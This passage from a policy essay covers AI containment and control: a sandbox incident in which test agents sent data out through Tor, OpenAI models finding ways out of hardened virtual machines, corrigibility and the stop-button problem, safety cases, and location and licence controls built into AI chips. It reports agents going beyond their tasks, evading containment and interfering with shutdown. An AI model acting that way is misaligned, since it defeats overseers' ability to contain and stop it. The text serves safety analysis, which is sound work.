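The agents did this between July 25 and July 28, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The problem may therefore have gone unnoticed for up to three days. Once it was flagged, staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

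The institute had deliberately left the sandbox open to the internet, so no agent needed to break out to reach it. The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. At Grenfell Tower, new cladding similarly undermined a fire plan that had once been reasonable.

The institute paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability and promised three changes before resuming them. It would allow internet access only where someone had justified it, and control that access in detail. It would monitor tests as they ran and be able to block actions outside the task. It would also redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and check that each task could be solved as intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved that way. On October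 1, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing.

That was 65 days after staff discovered the incident, which is very quick compared with train control or cockpit recorders. The institute owned the whole environment and could halt its own work while several teams improved it. It already used detailed network controls in all its other tests, so it mostly had to extend a known method. The institute calls this the first phase, and some of the work remains. An organisation whose customers used the environment every day would probably need longer.

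OpenAI's training environment took somewhat longer to retrofit. On October 23, about three months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment in which the company was resuming frontier training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. A company can fix the gaps its own models find, but a later model may find others, so the testing and repairs have to continue.

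Requiring approval before an agent posted on a public website might have stopped the invented identities at the first attempt. An approval step is easy to add where requests already pass through the host's software, but it slows the agent down. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% need approval, somebody has to make 100 careful decisions a day. It therefore makes sense to reserve approvals for actions that are hard to undo.

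### Safety documents before training continues

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. Before and while its own staff use a model, it tests how closely the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once customers have access, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

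Attention to risks during research is fairly new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development only if a model reached "Critical", its highest level of dangerous capability. For models at the next level down, "High", it required them before release. That rule made sense if most of the danger came from users, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

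OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate a model's misbehaviour. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

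*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that existing safety cases for AI have mostly started too late. They typically rely on tests of a finished model that found nothing wrong with it to justify its release. In aviation, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. For AI, comparable decisions would include whether to filter the pretraining data and whether to choose an architecture that hides reasoning.

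OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism by moving the argument into training. But it applies to reinforcement learning, which normally starts after pretraining. By then the developer has chosen the architecture and most of the data, and can explain those choices in a document but can't easily change them. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

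A more basic objection is that safety documents can become a formality. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, depending on who reads the document. If the managers who write and approve it also want the run to continue, they are unlikely to stop the run because of it. The document would have more effect if someone outside the project could keep the run on hold until the evidence improved.

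### Whether a model accepts being stopped

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues explained why this is hard to achieve in an agent that pursues a goal. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task and none if people stop it. If it expects a 20% chance of being stopped, its expected score is 8 points. Disabling the stop button without losing any points would raise that to 10, so the agent would prefer to disable it even if it had no fear of death.

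Soares and colleagues considered compensating the agent for being stopped. If it receives as many points when people stop it as it would have received by continuing, it gains nothing by disabling the stop button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it might break the button to save itself a little effort. If the compensation is too high, the agent gains by provoking people into stopping it. The researchers found no proposal that solved every part of the problem.

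The example is a warning about what training may reward, not a description of today's language models, which don't calculate such scores before they act. In several experiments, models sometimes interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a task. Training models to be persistent may make this worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for very long tasks saw it fail in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

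Developers can therefore train for corrigibility late, or try again in the next model. They can't yet confirm that the training has worked in every situation, so an external stop should not depend on that training. The AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion after its incident, writing that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Control Room meets this condition because ordinary software blocks the model's requests whether or not the model would have stopped when told to.

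Corrigibility is still worth having. If a model ignored an instruction to stop once in 100 times and the external switch also failed once in 100 times, both would fail together only once in 10,000 times, assuming the failures were independent. They might not be independent in practice, because a model that resists being stopped may also try to bypass the switch. Even a good external switch is therefore hardest to rely on when a model resists, which is also when it is most valuable.

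### Controls in chips and data centres

The operator of a data centre can stop any model running there by cutting the power or the network. If the training software saves its progress every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour of training. Hardware controls are meant for an operator who has smuggled the chips or stolen the weights and doesn't want to stop. Outsiders then need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, or have a way to limit their use.

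A seller can estimate a chip's location without adding anything to the chip. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

distance from the server ≤ 100 km × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Some recent AI chips already have keys suitable for this check, built in so that customers can verify their hardware. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, had built optional software for this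 kind of check.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. As introduced, the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require the checks. It also requires sellers to report chips found in unauthorized locations and orders a study of stronger mechanisms. The 180-day deadline is realistic for checks added in software but far too short for those that need a new circuit, because a new chip usually takes two to four years to design and put into production.

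Other proposals are listed below. The lead times are rough estimates.

| Measure | What it can do | Existing hardware | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Reveal that a chip has probably moved | Yes, if the chip has a suitable key | Months |
| Network monitoring | Detect or limit large training runs | Yes, with access to the data centre | Months to a year |
| Sealed enclosures | Make tampering with chips or monitors visible | Possibly, but cooling and repairs are difficult | A year or more |
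| Licences enforced by the chip | Stop or slow a chip when its licence expires | Only partly, through software | Two to four years, then replacement of old chips |

Network monitoring works because thousands of chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, while chips answering separate users' questions need much less traffic between distant groups. An inspector can attach equipment to the cables to detect this difference in traffic, or to limit traffic between groups so that a very large training run becomes impractically slow. The method gets weaker if developers learn to train with less communication, and the inspector has to be sure there are no hidden cables.

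In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a stronger control, in which a chip works fully only while it has a signed licence. The issuer stops the chip by not renewing the licence, which could take up to 30 days to take effect with a 30-day licence. The chip needs secure storage for its keys, and a clock or counter that its owner can't reset. Software can imitate some of this on an existing chip, but an owner with physical access to the chip has a much better chance of defeating it.

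The faster the world's AI computing power grows, the sooner new chips make up most of it. If the total doubled every year and every new chip had the licensing circuit, the share without it would halve each year, falling to an eighth after three years. But the old chips would still work, and someone who wanted to avoid the circuit could buy them.

The main objection to hardware controls is that somebody will abuse them. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches or back doors into chips, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. An attacker could steal the signing keys for a licensing system to bypass the control, or corrupt the system to shut down computers in hospitals and banks. A government could also threaten to cut off an ally. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in chips made for China, but the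 company denied that the chips had any. Buyers who share that suspicion may choose another supplier, as they did with Clipper.

The objection is much weaker against a location check than against a licence. The check reveals roughly where a chip is, which an exporter should know anyway, and can't switch the chip off. For licences, designers could require signatures from, say, three of five independent bodies. A thief with two keys then couldn't issue a licence, and two bodies couldn't shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws. Buyers could still go elsewhere, although few companies make comparable chips.

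Because a new circuit takes years, designers could include a licensing circuit in a chip before governments agree on whether to use it, and leave it switched off. This would keep the option open at little cost, as Collingridge recommended. But intruders could switch it on, as they did with the unused wiretap functions in Vodafone's Greek exchanges. The circuit would need strong protection and a separate record of any attempt to use it from the day the chip went on sale.
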